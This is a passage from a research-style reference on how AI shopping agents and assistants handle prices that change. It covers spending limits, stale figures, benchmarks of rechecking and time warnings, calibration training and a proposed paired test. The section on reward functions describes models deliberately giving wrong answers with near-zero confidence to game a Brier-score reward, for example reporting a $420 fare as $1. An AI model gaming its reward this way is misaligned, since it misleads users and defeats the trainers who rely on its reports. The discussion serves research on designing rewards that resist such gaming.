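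De Valois-Franklin and colleagues explain that the merchant's signature proves that the merchant committed to the stated terms, not that the terms are true or that the cart matches the user's request. The signature also helps only where merchants have adopted a protocol. In September 2026 the researchers found a UCP profile at just 28 of the 429 websites they could check. They examined four large merchants in detail and found no signed offer before the point of purchase, so until then the agent's own record was the only evidence of what it had seen. They stopped before the checkout, where a signed offer might have appeared.

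### A $200 limit, a $185 quote and two final totals

Suppose a user wants a flight for no more than $200. At 10:15 the agent finds one for $185 including taxes and fees. It checks again just before paying, and the total has gone up. What it should do depends on the new total and what the user has agreed to.

| What the user has | If the total is now $192 | If the total is now $206 |
|---|---|---|
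| An agreement to pay $185 | Ask again | Ask again |
| An agreement to pay up to $200 | Buy, and report the $7 increase | Don't buy; ask again |
| A firm quote of $185 that hasn't expired | Pay $185 | Pay $185 |

The $192 total is harder to judge than the table suggests, because people don't always make clear what they are agreeing to. A user might mention a $200 budget at the start and later reply "yes, book it" to a fare of $185. The agent can't be sure whether that reply covers $192. It can avoid the problem by asking a better question when it gives the quote:

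> The total is $185, but the airline isn't holding that price. If it changes before I pay, may I go up to $200 without asking you again?

Even with that permission, the agent shouldn't treat every total under $200 as equally good. If it rejected a similar flight at $188 earlier, that flight may now be the better choice.

If the total comes to $206, the agent should stop, even though that is only 3% over the user's $200 limit. It can't tell whether the user chose $200 as a round number or because that was all the money in the account.

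### The cost of asking too often

Asking again after every change would prevent unauthorised increases, but waiting for an answer can leave the user worse off. Someone who was willing to pay $185 normally loses at most $7 by paying $192 instead of taking their next-best choice, provided that choice hasn't become cheaper. The loss could be larger if the extra charge caused another problem, such as an overdraft fee. But if the agent waits an hour for an answer, the fare could rise to $206 and the user could lose a flight they could afford. In the airline case, the customer could have been up to $140 worse off, so a question would clearly have been worth the delay.

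Frequent questions may also teach people to approve without reading. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, but they counted how many messages each simulated customer had to send. Mistral-Large-3 required the most, with an average of 7.05 in retail tasks and 5.76 in airline tasks, yet it was the worst at respecting customers' wishes. In the $209 conversation, it asked the customer to confirm the free bags, the change of name and the upgrade, but it gave the wrong price for the upgrade.

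A reasonable rule is to ask when the total exceeds the amount the user approved, or when another important term changes, such as the right to a refund. The agent can report smaller changes after it has paid. When it does have to ask, it should give both totals and make clear that it hasn't bought anything:

> The total has gone up from $185 to $206 since 10:15. That's $6 over your limit, so I haven't bought the ticket. Would you like to raise your limit, or should I look for another flight?

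Asking for a new limit is better than asking for consent to exactly $206, because the fare could reach $210 before the user replies and the agent would have to ask again. A limit of $215 avoids that, but lets the agent spend up to $9 more than the flight costs now.

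## Tests of whether assistants notice that a figure is out of date

An agent that checks the total just before paying will catch most price rises, but an assistant that only answers questions has no fixed moment to check. If it read a fare at 10:15 and the user asks about it at noon, it has to judge whether the old figure is still good enough. If it wrongly decides that it is, it has no reason to recheck the fare or warn the user. If it treats every figure as stale, it will slow the conversation with needless searches and warnings.

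Researchers have tested whether assistants find the current figure, whether they recheck an old one when they should, and whether they mention a problem with timing without being asked. Most tests score only one of these.

### How far a price is likely to have moved

For a share, an assistant can make a rough estimate from the time elapsed and the daily volatility, which is the standard deviation of the share's daily percentage changes. If price changes in different periods are independent, their variances add up. The variance over four minutes is then four times the variance over one minute, but the typical movement is the square root of the variance, so it only doubles. This gives

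typical movement = daily volatility × √(minutes elapsed ÷ minutes in the trading day)

US stock exchanges are normally open for 390 minutes a day. For a $200 share with a daily volatility of 2%, the typical movement in 15 minutes is

2% × √(15 ÷ 390) ≈ 0.39%

or about $0.78.

| Trading time since the price was read | Typical movement | On a $200 share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.10% | $0.20 |
| 15 minutes | 0.39% | $0.78 |
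| 1 hour | 0.78% | $1.57 |
| 1 day | 2.00% | $4.00 |
| 5 days | 4.47% | $8.94 |

These movements aren't limits. If price changes follow a normal distribution, about one in three will be larger.

The formula can also help in choosing when to recheck, based on the smallest difference that matters to the user. The typical movement reaches $1 after about 24 minutes and $2 after about 98 minutes, or four times as long.

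The assumption behind the formula often fails. A share's price can move more in the minute after a company reports its profits than in the rest of the day, and large movements tend to cluster. Daily volatility usually includes price changes while the exchange is closed, so spreading it over 390 minutes exaggerates the movement in a quiet session.

Many consumer prices change in sudden jumps. An air fare may stay the same for hours and then jump by $40, so the chance that it has changed is more useful than how much it typically moves. If a fare had a constant 10% chance of changing each hour, the chance that it was still the same after three hours would be 0.9³, or about 73%. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026), a study of how new information overtakes decisions that AI models have already made, also assumes a constant rate of change and lists this as a limitation.

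*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) introduces RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions labelled by how soon their answers are likely to change. The 12 possible labels run from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". For 1,121 of the questions, the right label depends on the situation. The paper gives the example of the Olympic medal table, whose leader can change within hours during the Games but not between them.

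The researchers tested six open models. The best, Gemma 3 (27B), chose the right label for 52% of questions and the right or a neighbouring one for 79%. The labels came from another language model, and graduate students agreed with only 76% of them in a sample, so an assistant that judged exactly as people do might not score much higher than 76%.

Gemma was much worse at adjusting to circumstances. For each question, the researchers gave it two short descriptions of the situation that called for different labels. With its best prompt, it was right 47% of the time for one description and 45% for the other, but it got both right for only 15% of questions. If the two results had been independent, that figure would have been about 21%, so Gemma probably often gave the same label for both descriptions. Newer and larger models may do better. RecencyQA tests the judgement that should come before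 a decision to recheck, not the decision itself, the figure or the words given to the user.

### Deciding whether to recheck

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of conversations called TicToc to test whether assistants recheck earlier results. In a typical conversation, an assistant looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the old result could answer. The assistant can either rely on that result or call the tool again.

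The researchers devised 76 scenarios and sorted them by how quickly the information changes. GPT-4o wrote conversations based on their examples, and 1,864 remained after checks by another model and by people. Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before the user's last question.

| How quickly the information changes | Example | Average short, medium and long gaps |
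|---|---|---|
| Slowly (29 scenarios) | A bank's advertised savings rate | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months |
| Moderately (25 scenarios) | Flights and hotel rooms | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days |
| Quickly (22 scenarios) | The price in a live auction | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. They could vote for a direct answer (0 points), lean towards one (1), lean towards a new check (2) or vote for a new check (3). The researchers dropped the versions with an average score between 0.5 and 2.5, because people were unsure about them, and kept the other 3,016.

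The researchers seem to have made a mistake in describing this step. They describe averages below 0.5 as votes for a new check, although 0 on their scale means a direct answer. An appendix uses the scale correctly, and training models on those scores improved the models' results, so the mistake is probably in the wording, not the scoring. They report that people wanted a new check in 1,112 versions and a direct answer in 1,904, but because of the mistake, these counts could be the other way round.

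The score gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size:

score = ½ × (share of recheck cases in which the model rechecked + share of direct-answer cases in which it didn't)

A model that always rechecks scores 50%, as does one that never rechecks. A model scores 60% if it rechecks in 80% of the cases where people wanted it to and in 60% of the cases where they didn't.

Without timestamps, the 18 models had no direct way to tell how much time had passed, and most did about as well as guessing. The best scored just over 55%. Even when every message carried its date and time, no model reached 65%. With timestamps, most models rechecked more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", made no difference to most models and added at most four percentage points for the rest.

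The models seemed to use conversation length as a substitute for elapsed time. They rechecked more often after many messages, even among conversations with similar time gaps. Six Qwen3 models also seemed to ignore the time when reasoning, since fewer than 4% of each model's reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

Telling models to "be aware of the time elapsed" had little or no effect. A longer prompt with examples considerably improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but it did little for most of the other models. In one example, a houseplant's soil was wet at the last reading, so another reading would be pointless after five minutes but necessary after four days.

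Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five small open models with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to give the response people preferred and less likely to give the one they rejected. They required a wider separation between the two responses when people agreed more strongly. All five models improved sharply on 26 scenarios they hadn't seen in training, including hotel prices and live auctions, so they hadn't simply memorised which scenarios need a check. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models would improve as much.

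TicToc measures how well models agree with people's opinions, and people can also misjudge how often a hotel changes its prices. The researchers never checked whether a figure had really changed. They left out 46% of the versions because people were unsure, although an assistant will face many such cases. The models they tested are now old.

An assistant that rechecks at the right time can still give the old figure. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports a test with 130 questions about current values. Only 0.8% of the model's answers were out of date when its context contained just the current value, compared with 14.6% when the context also included the old value, in the form "was A; is now B". If a fare rises from $420 to $465 during a conversation, both prices usually remain in the text the model reads, so an assistant could easily make this kind of error.

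### Finding the current figure

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores the figure an assistant gives. Fixed answers would go out of date as prices change, so it stores each question with a short program that looks up the answer in a professional financial database. A question might ask for a company's closing price on the latest trading day. Its wording stays the same, but the program runs every day and saves a new dated answer.

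Six models with ordinary web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 76.2%, and Kimi K3 did worst. Everyday questions would probably be easier, because the researchers dropped the types of question that every model had answered correctly in an earlier trial.

The researchers also tracked 109 answers from 14 to 16 September 2026, and 76 of them (70%) changed at least once. They graded earlier answers against later ones, allowing for small differences, to find out how long a copied answer would stay correct.

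| Answer from | Marked against | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 15 September | 66 of 109 |
| 15 September | 16 September | 68 of 109 |
| 14 September | 16 September | 71 of 109 |

Only five more answers were wrong after two days than after one. Most of the questions had answers that change either almost every trading day or hardly at all. Four answers from 14 September were wrong on the 15th but acceptable again on the 16th.

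Age alone was a poor guide to whether a figure was out of date. The answers to all 18 questions about US share prices and trading changed, but a Chinese deposit rate of 1.30%, dated 15 January, was still current after eight months. A share price that old would be almost useless. An assistant that warned about every figure more than a week old would have cast doubt on the deposit rate, which was correct.

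The models seldom made mistakes because they searched too little. Sometimes they found a slightly different figure from the one the question asked for, such as a share price that a website had adjusted differently. For a rarely traded share, they treated the latest calendar day as the latest trading session, although nobody had traded the share that day.

The marking was also stricter than many users would need. Models that gave China's two-year government bond yield as 1.247% got no credit because the official figure was 1.2439%, a difference of about 0.31 yuan a year on 10,000 yuan. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers were stale or misleading.

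### Marking a moving price and its source

A fair test also has to specify the time a price refers to. Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *FINSEARCHCOMP*, tested models on current prices only after the relevant market had closed, so the right answer couldn't change during the test. They also set error margins for different assets based on how much their prices usually move.

FinSearchComp has 635 questions, some about current prices and others about historical figures. In August 2025, Grok 4 scored highest on the global questions, at 68.9%, about six points below financial experts who could use search tools. This score includes historical questions, so it doesn't measure how well Grok found current prices. Another language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers about 92% of the time on current prices and at least 95% of the time on historical figures. This suggests that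 changing figures are harder to mark as well as to find.

Error margins can let a stale price pass. Suppose a marker accepts any answer within 1% of the latest closing price of a share whose daily volatility is 2%. If the share's daily changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the previous day's price would pass about 38% of the time. A narrower margin would catch more old prices but also reject correct ones that differ slightly between sources.

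*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a marking rule for an answer that gives Bank of America's share price on 8 August 2024 as $39.53. The source gives that price for 1 August, so the marker must label the answer "contradicted" even though the numbers match.

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scores the sources as well as the figure. Finance experts wrote 123 tasks and divided the marking into 701 criteria, including whether a source is authoritative and valid for the relevant period. One task asks the model to compare Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada with the total for US social media, using data available on 30 June 2026. The answer is 72.45%, but a model that gives only that number loses most of the marks, because it must also identify both sources and show the figures it took from them.

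Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of the criteria but met every criterion in only 69.1% of the tasks. In the tasks where the researchers could separate the answer from the evidence, the 15 model configurations gave 1,150 correct answers, of which 201 (17.5%) lacked some of the required evidence. This rate ranged from 8.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Missing evidence doesn't necessarily mean the source was out of date, because the model may have left out an intermediate figure. The Meta task also tells the model which date to use. People who ask an assistant for a mortgage rate seldom specify a date, so the assistant has to work out how recent the figure needs to be.

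### Speaking up without being asked

*Before You Continue* (2026) scored what assistants told users. It introduced TASC, a set of 3,418 test inputs about everyday activities with time limits. In most of them, the user asks for help with something the limit affects without mentioning the limit.

In one conversation, the user is due at 11:30 for a tooth extraction under sedation. The assistant has already explained that the user must stop drinking clear fluids two hours before arriving. At 10:05, the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cutoff had passed 35 minutes earlier.

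The researchers tested 13 models. They also asked some direct questions about elapsed time, to find out whether the models could do the arithmetic.

| What the model did | Average of 13 models | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated the time correctly when asked | 92.4% | 98.7% |
| Warned the user when the action broke the rule | 30.5% | 84.9% |
| Warned the user when the action was allowed | 1.95% | 6.98% |
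| Asked about the time when it was missing | 3.7% | 16.7% |

Poor arithmetic explains few of the failures. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, every model received both a direct question about time and an ordinary request. When a model answered the direct question correctly, it still failed to warn the user in 62.1% of cases. Stating the elapsed time in the model's instructions corrected only about half of these failures.

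In matched cases, models warned the user 36.1% of the time when every message had a timestamp. They did so 18.6% of the time when they had only the current time and the user's statement of when the earlier event happened, although this was enough to work out the answer. As far as the researchers know, widely used chat products don't timestamp each message, so their users may get even fewer warnings. In TicToc, timestamps also often led to needless checks, which suggests that developers need to both provide timestamps and train models to use them.

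Claude Opus 5 gave by far the most correct warnings, but also the most false ones. If one request in 20 broke a rule and Opus 5 behaved as it did in the test, then in 1,000 requests it would correctly warn about 42 of the 50 violations, but also give about 66 false warnings. The real number of false warnings should be lower, because most of the permitted actions in the test were deliberately close to the limit.

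Language models also marked these replies. On a sample from the main set, a human marker agreed with them only moderately, so small differences between the tested models may not be reliable. The gap between 92.4% and 30.5% is much too large for marking errors to explain.

TASC covers subjects such as medicines, food, drying paint and travel deadlines, but it doesn't test whether models warn that a price may have changed. Its results probably apply best to firm quotes, because these have deadlines too. If an airline holds a fare until noon and the user comes back at 1 pm to ask which seat to choose, the assistant should first mention that the hold has expired. An ordinary fare has no such deadline, so the assistant has to judge how likely it is to have changed.

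The marking would also need to change. TASC gives no credit for a reply that mentions the time without changing its advice, which is reasonable when someone is about to drink before sedation. For a fare, giving the as-of time may be enough.

### Scoring the words of a notice

For prices and interest rates, the words given to the user are the least tested of the three. LiveSearch and FinSearchComp score the figure, FinFIRST adds its sources, and TicToc scores the decision to recheck. Suppose that an assistant read a fare at 10:15, the user asks about it at noon, and the airline's website is no longer responding. The assistant might give either of these replies:

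> The fare is $420.

> The fare was $420 at 10:15, but I can't reach the airline's website to recheck it. It may have changed, so I suggest looking at the price there before you decide.

LiveSearch grades only the final figure, so it would give both replies the same mark. TicToc would also treat them alike, because it records only whether the assistant tried to check again.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of what AI agents disclose to users, describes a method that could separate them. The marker counts information as disclosed only if it can quote the exact words from the reply, and it must not guess what the agent meant. For a fare, the marker could look for words that give the as-of time, explain what could change and suggest what to do, none of which appear in the bare reply.

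Such a test would also need cases where a notice is unnecessary. Otherwise, an assistant could score well by adding the same disclaimer to every figure. TicToc's time gaps could provide these cases, such as one where the assistant read a savings rate three minutes earlier. The grader should also reject vague wording such as "prices may change".

All these tests end when the assistant replies, but the user may not act until hours later. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* makes a similar point about AI agents, whose decisions can be right when made but wrong by the time they are carried out. To test for this, a grader could raise the fare from $420 to $465 after the reply and check whether each sentence is still true. "The fare was $420 at 10:15" would pass, but "The fare is $420" would fail.

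## Training assistants to say how long a figure will hold

Developers can describe in written guidance how an assistant should present figures that may change, and reward that behaviour in training. OpenAI's guidance only partly covers figures that are correct now but may soon change. Several recent training methods teach a model to judge whether its answer is correct, but a model could do that perfectly and still be unable to predict how long the answer will stay correct.

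### OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the company's models to mention uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when they are less sure or when a mistake would have worse consequences for the user. This is a sensible rule for prices, since a warning that a price may change matters most to someone who is about to pay.

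The section also lists causes of uncertainty, including two that are close to the problem of changeable figures. One is outdated information, which can result from "rapidly changing circumstances", and the other is a prediction about the future. A fare the assistant read a minute ago fits neither well, because it isn't out of date and the user hasn't asked for a forecast. But the user will pay whatever the airline charges when they book, so the answer needs some of the caution that a forecast would.

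The closest example is a question about the population of Paraguay. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the assistant searches the web, dates the figure ("As of January 8, 2025") and names its source. In the answer OpenAI rejects, the assistant gives the 2022 census count as the current population. The example shows how to date a figure, but not how to say what could change it or how long it will hold. The approved answer is also too precise. It puts the population at "approximately 6,972,807", although OpenAI asks models in the same section to use round numbers for quantities they are uncertain about.

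OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If an answer contains a figure that may change, its place in this ranking depends on when someone marks it. "The fare is $420" drops from best to worst when the fare rises. A marker who checks immediately and treats any notice as a hedge would prefer that answer to one that adds a notice that the fare may change. "The fare was $420 at 10:15" avoids this problem because it is confident and stays right after the fare changes.

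OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later revision of the document, dated 18 August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". But the notes also list a March 2026 change to GPT-5.3 Instant, made in response to user feedback, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Users are right to dislike caveats that tell them nothing, but training a model to drop caveats in general could also remove useful ones, such as a reminder to recheck a fare before buying.

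Written guidance doesn't guarantee that an assistant will say how long a figure will hold. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they follow it. The advice on uncertainty is also a "guideline", the level of instruction that developers and users can most easily override. If a travel company asks for prices in as few words as possible, the assistant might not mention that they may change.

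An assistant also needs access to the current time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 30 October 2026 developers using its Agents API have been able to turn on an experimental setting, off by default, that periodically gives the model the time. This should help an agent detect that three hours have passed since it read a fare, though models in earlier tests often failed to use the timestamps they had.

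### Scoring a prediction that a price will hold

A developer can go beyond guidance by rewarding a model for stating accurate probabilities. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If an assistant gives 100 fares a 70% chance of holding until evening and about 70 of them do, it is well calibrated at that level.

The Brier score, a common measure of such predictions, is

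(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an assistant reads a fare of $420 and predicts that the price will be within 1% of that in an hour, meaning between $415.80 and $424.20. If such predictions come true 70% of the time, the assistant's expected score depends on the probability it states.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
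|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 0.2100 |
| 95% | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0.3000 |

Saying 70% gives the best expected score because it is the true chance. If q is the true chance, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The assistant can reduce the first part to zero by being honest, but it can reduce the second only by learning more about which prices hold. Suppose it learns that half of the fares have a 95% chance of holding and the other half have a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but stating the right probability for each group would lower its expected score from 0.21 to about 0.15.

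### Rewards that favour a wrong answer

The Brier score works well when the prediction is fixed, but a model in training usually chooses its own answer as well as its confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the only reward is a low Brier score, a model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence close to zero than by trying to answer correctly.

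Adding one point for a correct answer solves the problem only if the Brier score isn't weighted too heavily. The table shows the expected reward for a model that tries to answer and states its true chance of being right. For comparison, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0.

| Reward | 70% chance of being right | 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −0.21 | −0.21 |
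| 1 if correct, minus the Brier score | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 if correct, minus twice the Brier score | 0.28 | −0.12 |

With the last reward, the model still does best on the easier question by trying it, but on the harder one by giving up. Tan and colleagues prove that the combined reward is safe as long as the Brier score counts for no more than the correctness point. In their experiments on reading and mathematics questions, models could learn to exploit unsafe rewards selectively, while the safe rewards were resistant to this.

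An assistant trained on prices could exploit a bad reward in the same way. It could report a $420 fare as $1, give a 0% chance that the real price will be within 1% of that in an hour, and earn a perfect Brier score. It could also predict that the fare will stay between $1 and $10,000, which is almost certainly true but useless. A trainer should therefore reward the correct current fare separately, and should set the margin and time period instead of leaving them to the assistant.

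### Cutting calibration error from 41.99% to 7.2%

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state the chance that its answer was wrong. They had the model answer each question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, since wide variation suggested that the model was unsure. To convert this variation into a probability of error, they used a separate set of questions for which another language model had marked the answers right or wrong.

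That probability became the target for training. The model saw a question and an answer it had already given, reasoned about how uncertain it was, and stated a probability u. If the target was t, its reward was

1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

The model therefore got the highest reward, 0.95, for any probability within five percentage points of the target. Because the answers were fixed before this step, it couldn't improve its reward by answering badly.

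The researchers compared this method with a reward based on the Brier score alone. They trained the model on general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and also tested it on school mathematics problems it hadn't trained on. To calculate calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps. The table also shows how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

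| Version of the model | Calibration error, general knowledge | Separating right from wrong, general knowledge | Calibration error, mathematics | Separating right from wrong, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.99% | 51.89% | 32.22% | 53.79% |
| Original, reasoning first | 34.17% | 66.18% | 22.25% | 62.17% |
| Trained on the Brier score | 15.70% | 83.36% | 33.28% | 66.89% |
| Trained on variation between answers | 7.2% | 81.53% | 3.15% | 66.73% |

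The improvement on general knowledge is large, and training on the variation between answers also worked much better on the unfamiliar mathematics problems. But a low calibration error doesn't necessarily mean the model can tell a good answer from a bad one. In mathematics, the model trained on variation had a calibration error of only 3.15%, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the version trained on the Brier score. An assistant could get a calibration error near zero by giving every figure a 70% chance of holding, if 70% of them did, but a user couldn't tell from this whether an air fare or a savings rate was more likely to change.

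Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, a small one, so the size of the improvement may differ for the much larger models in commercial assistants.

### Matching hedges to confidence

OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer requests them. Most users therefore never see a probability, so the wording has to match the model's underlying probability estimate.

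In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to express confidence that matched their internal confidence. They estimated a model's internal confidence from how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. During training, the model attached a confidence score to each sentence and earned a reward when the score was close to this estimate. It also earned rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matched its accuracy.

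The researchers added a step in which the model predicted how well its scores matched its internal confidence. Among answers whose scores matched better than average, training gave extra weight to those where the model had predicted the match accurately. A separate language model then replaced the scores with suitable hedges.

The models were trained on 2,000 questions from one collection and then tested on questions from ten collections. The table shows the average match between expressed and internal confidence, where 1 is perfect.

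| Model | Original | Trained, with numerical scores | Trained, with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both small models did better than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the larger models had special instructions for expressing confidence. The prediction step seems to have mattered, since without it Qwen3 scored 0.51, slightly worse than before training.

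A model that learned last year's average mortgage rate in training may repeat it with high internal confidence, so rewarding a match between stated and internal confidence would favour a firm answer even though the figure is out of date. Liu and colleagues also reward accuracy, but that would penalise the outdated figure only if the trainer had kept the list of correct answers up to date.

Readers also interpret hedges differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes each hedge by the range of probabilities that readers might take from it. "Probably" might suggest 60% to one reader and 80% to another. The researchers collected hedges from three commercial models, put them into sample sentences and had three small open models rate how confident each sentence sounded. The resulting dictionary lists the spread of ratings for each hedge.

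To revise an answer, the system estimates how likely it is to be correct and finds the five hedges in the dictionary that best match that estimate. A language model then rewrites the answer using these hedges. The original model needs no further training, so developers could use the method with models they can't modify.

Yeh and colleagues tested the rewriting on answers from five open models to three sets of questions. It reduced calibration error by up to 58%. A measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right fell by up to 66%. Wrong answers that everyone would read as confident score worst on this measure. On multiple-choice exam questions, surprise fell by only about 10% to 22%, depending on how the system had estimated the chance of a correct answer.

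The same three small models also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded. The researchers had checked the models' ratings against human ones, but that doesn't show whether the new wording would help people make better decisions. Earlier experiments found that hedges on correct answers can make people less accurate, so a system could do harm if it chose a suitable hedge but applied it to the wrong kind of uncertainty.

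### Using later prices to train an assistant

These methods would probably not detect the uncertainty in a price that the assistant has just read. If an airline's website shows $420, an assistant will report $420 every time someone asks it to read the page. Jenane's method and Liu's would both assign high confidence because the answers are consistent. That confidence would be justified for the current fare, but the consistency is not evidence of what the fare will be at noon.

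Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a fixed set of correct answers. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but the correct answer to "What does this flight cost?" changes whenever the fare does. To teach an assistant how long an answer will stay correct, a trainer needs a label that records what happened later. The right label depends on why the figure might differ from the price the user pays or the final figure the publisher reports.

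| Kind of figure | What the trainer should record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile | The same seller's price after a set time | A fare of $420 at 10:15 and $465 at noon |
| Conditional | What people in different circumstances would pay | A lender's rates for credit scores of 780 and 640 |
| Provisional | The publisher's later estimates | US growth of 3.4% in the first estimate and 4.3% in the second |

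For the conditional figure, the assistant needs to learn to ask for the credit score or state the condition, and later prices wouldn't help it learn that.

For air fares, a trainer could record prices on several thousand routes, then check them again after an hour, a day and a week. The assistant would see the original fare and the time, and estimate the chance that the price would stay within 1%. The trainer could then use the later price to calculate the Brier score. To estimate a 70% chance to within about five percentage points, the trainer would need roughly 320 independent fares, and more in practice because an airline may change many fares at once.

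The trainer should also test the assistant on prices from after the training period. An assistant that learned from a quiet month might greatly overestimate how long fares hold before a holiday. If the assistant can search the web during training, the trainer must block pages that show the later price, or the assistant could learn to look up the answer instead of predicting it.

Trainers could also use later prices to teach an assistant when to recheck. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A sensible player answers only when its chance of being right is above t. Suppose an assistant can repeat an old fare or recheck it, and the trainer sets t at 80%. Repeating a fare that is still correct earns 1 point, repeating one that has changed loses 4, and rechecking earns 0. If fares have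 a 10% chance of changing each hour, the assistant should repeat the old one for about two hours and then recheck.

Cheng and colleagues trained small models on people's opinions about when to recheck, whereas later prices would give an assistant direct evidence.

For some figures, a tool may work better than training. A tool that shows how often a fare changed over the past month, for example, could give the assistant a more current estimate of how long the fare will hold than anything it learned months ago. The assistant would still need to learn when to use the tool and how to explain the result.

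Assistants also need different training in wording. "I think the fare is $420" expresses doubt about the current price, even if the assistant chose the hedge based on the chance that the price will last. A developer could adapt the dictionary of hedges by asking people how likely they think they are to pay $420 tonight, instead of how likely the sentence is to be correct. The dictionary could then include phrases such as "the airline is holding this until 6 pm" and "this fare often changes within a day".

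### A proposed test with paired questions

The following test is this reference's own proposal. It consists of pairs of questions that differ in only one detail, which determines whether the user needs a notice.

| What differs | User needs a notice | User doesn't need a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | A train fare changes with demand | The operator has fixed the fare until 31 December |
| Conditions | A membership price is only for students, and the user hasn't said whether they are one | The user has said that they have a valid student card |
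| Elapsed time | The assistant read a hotel price three hours ago, and the user is booking now | The assistant read it three seconds ago |

A marker gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. When the user needs a notice, the score is

F × S × (1 + B) ÷ 2

F is 1 if the answer keeps the exact figure, and 0 if it omits the figure or makes it vague. S is 1 if the notice is specific, meaning it tells the user what to do and gives the as-of time, the cause of a possible change or the condition. B is 1 if the notice is in the same sentence as the figure or the next one. A specific notice at the end of a long answer therefore earns half the marks, while "prices may change" earns none, wherever it appears.

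When the user doesn't need a notice, the score is F × N, where N is 1 if the answer contains no needless warning. A date alone doesn't count as a warning. The pair's score is the product of the two scores, so an assistant can't pass by treating both questions alike.

Suppose that an assistant reads a train fare of $42 at 10:15 on 5 December. Five minutes later, the user asks how much the ticket is and mentions that they will buy it tonight. In one version, the operator's website explains that the fare changes with demand. A good answer would be:

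> The ticket was $42 at 10:15, but the fare changes with demand, so check it again before you pay tonight.

In the other version, the website shows that the operator has fixed the fare until 31 December. Now a shorter answer is better:

> The ticket is $42.

The table shows how the test would score these answers and some common alternatives.

| What the assistant does | Changing fare | Fixed fare | Pair |
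|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only the fare both times | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds "prices may change" both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the time and tells the user to recheck both times | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says "around $40" both times, with a notice only when needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a specific notice only when needed, but at the end of a long answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives a specific notice only when needed, beside the fare | 1 | 1 | 1 |

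Developers should also report the scores separately, because multiplying them hides where an assistant went wrong. The first and third assistants both score 0 for the pair, but one needs to learn to warn people and the other needs to learn when to stop warning them.

### Asking readers what they expect to pay

The next stage of the test would check what readers understand, which marks for wording can't show. It would give each reader one of the answers and ask for the lowest and highest price they think they might pay tonight. It would also ask them to choose what they would do next, such as buy now, recheck tonight or look for another train.

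Each person should see only one version, because someone who saw both would probably notice what the researchers were testing. A good notice should lead more people to buy early or recheck when the fare can change, while few should do either for fear of an increase when it is fixed. If 70% of readers planned to act on a possible change with the changing fare and 15% did with the fixed one, the difference would be 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than 10 points for groups of 200 people each.

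The price question would identify notices that frighten people. If readers of the good answer thought the $42 fare could reach $150 by evening, the notice would have failed even if they all planned to recheck. The researchers could compare people's expectations with the fares the operator charged that evening, averaged over many routes and days. People's responses would still show only what they intended to do, and some who plan to recheck will forget.

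### Rewards that produce boilerplate

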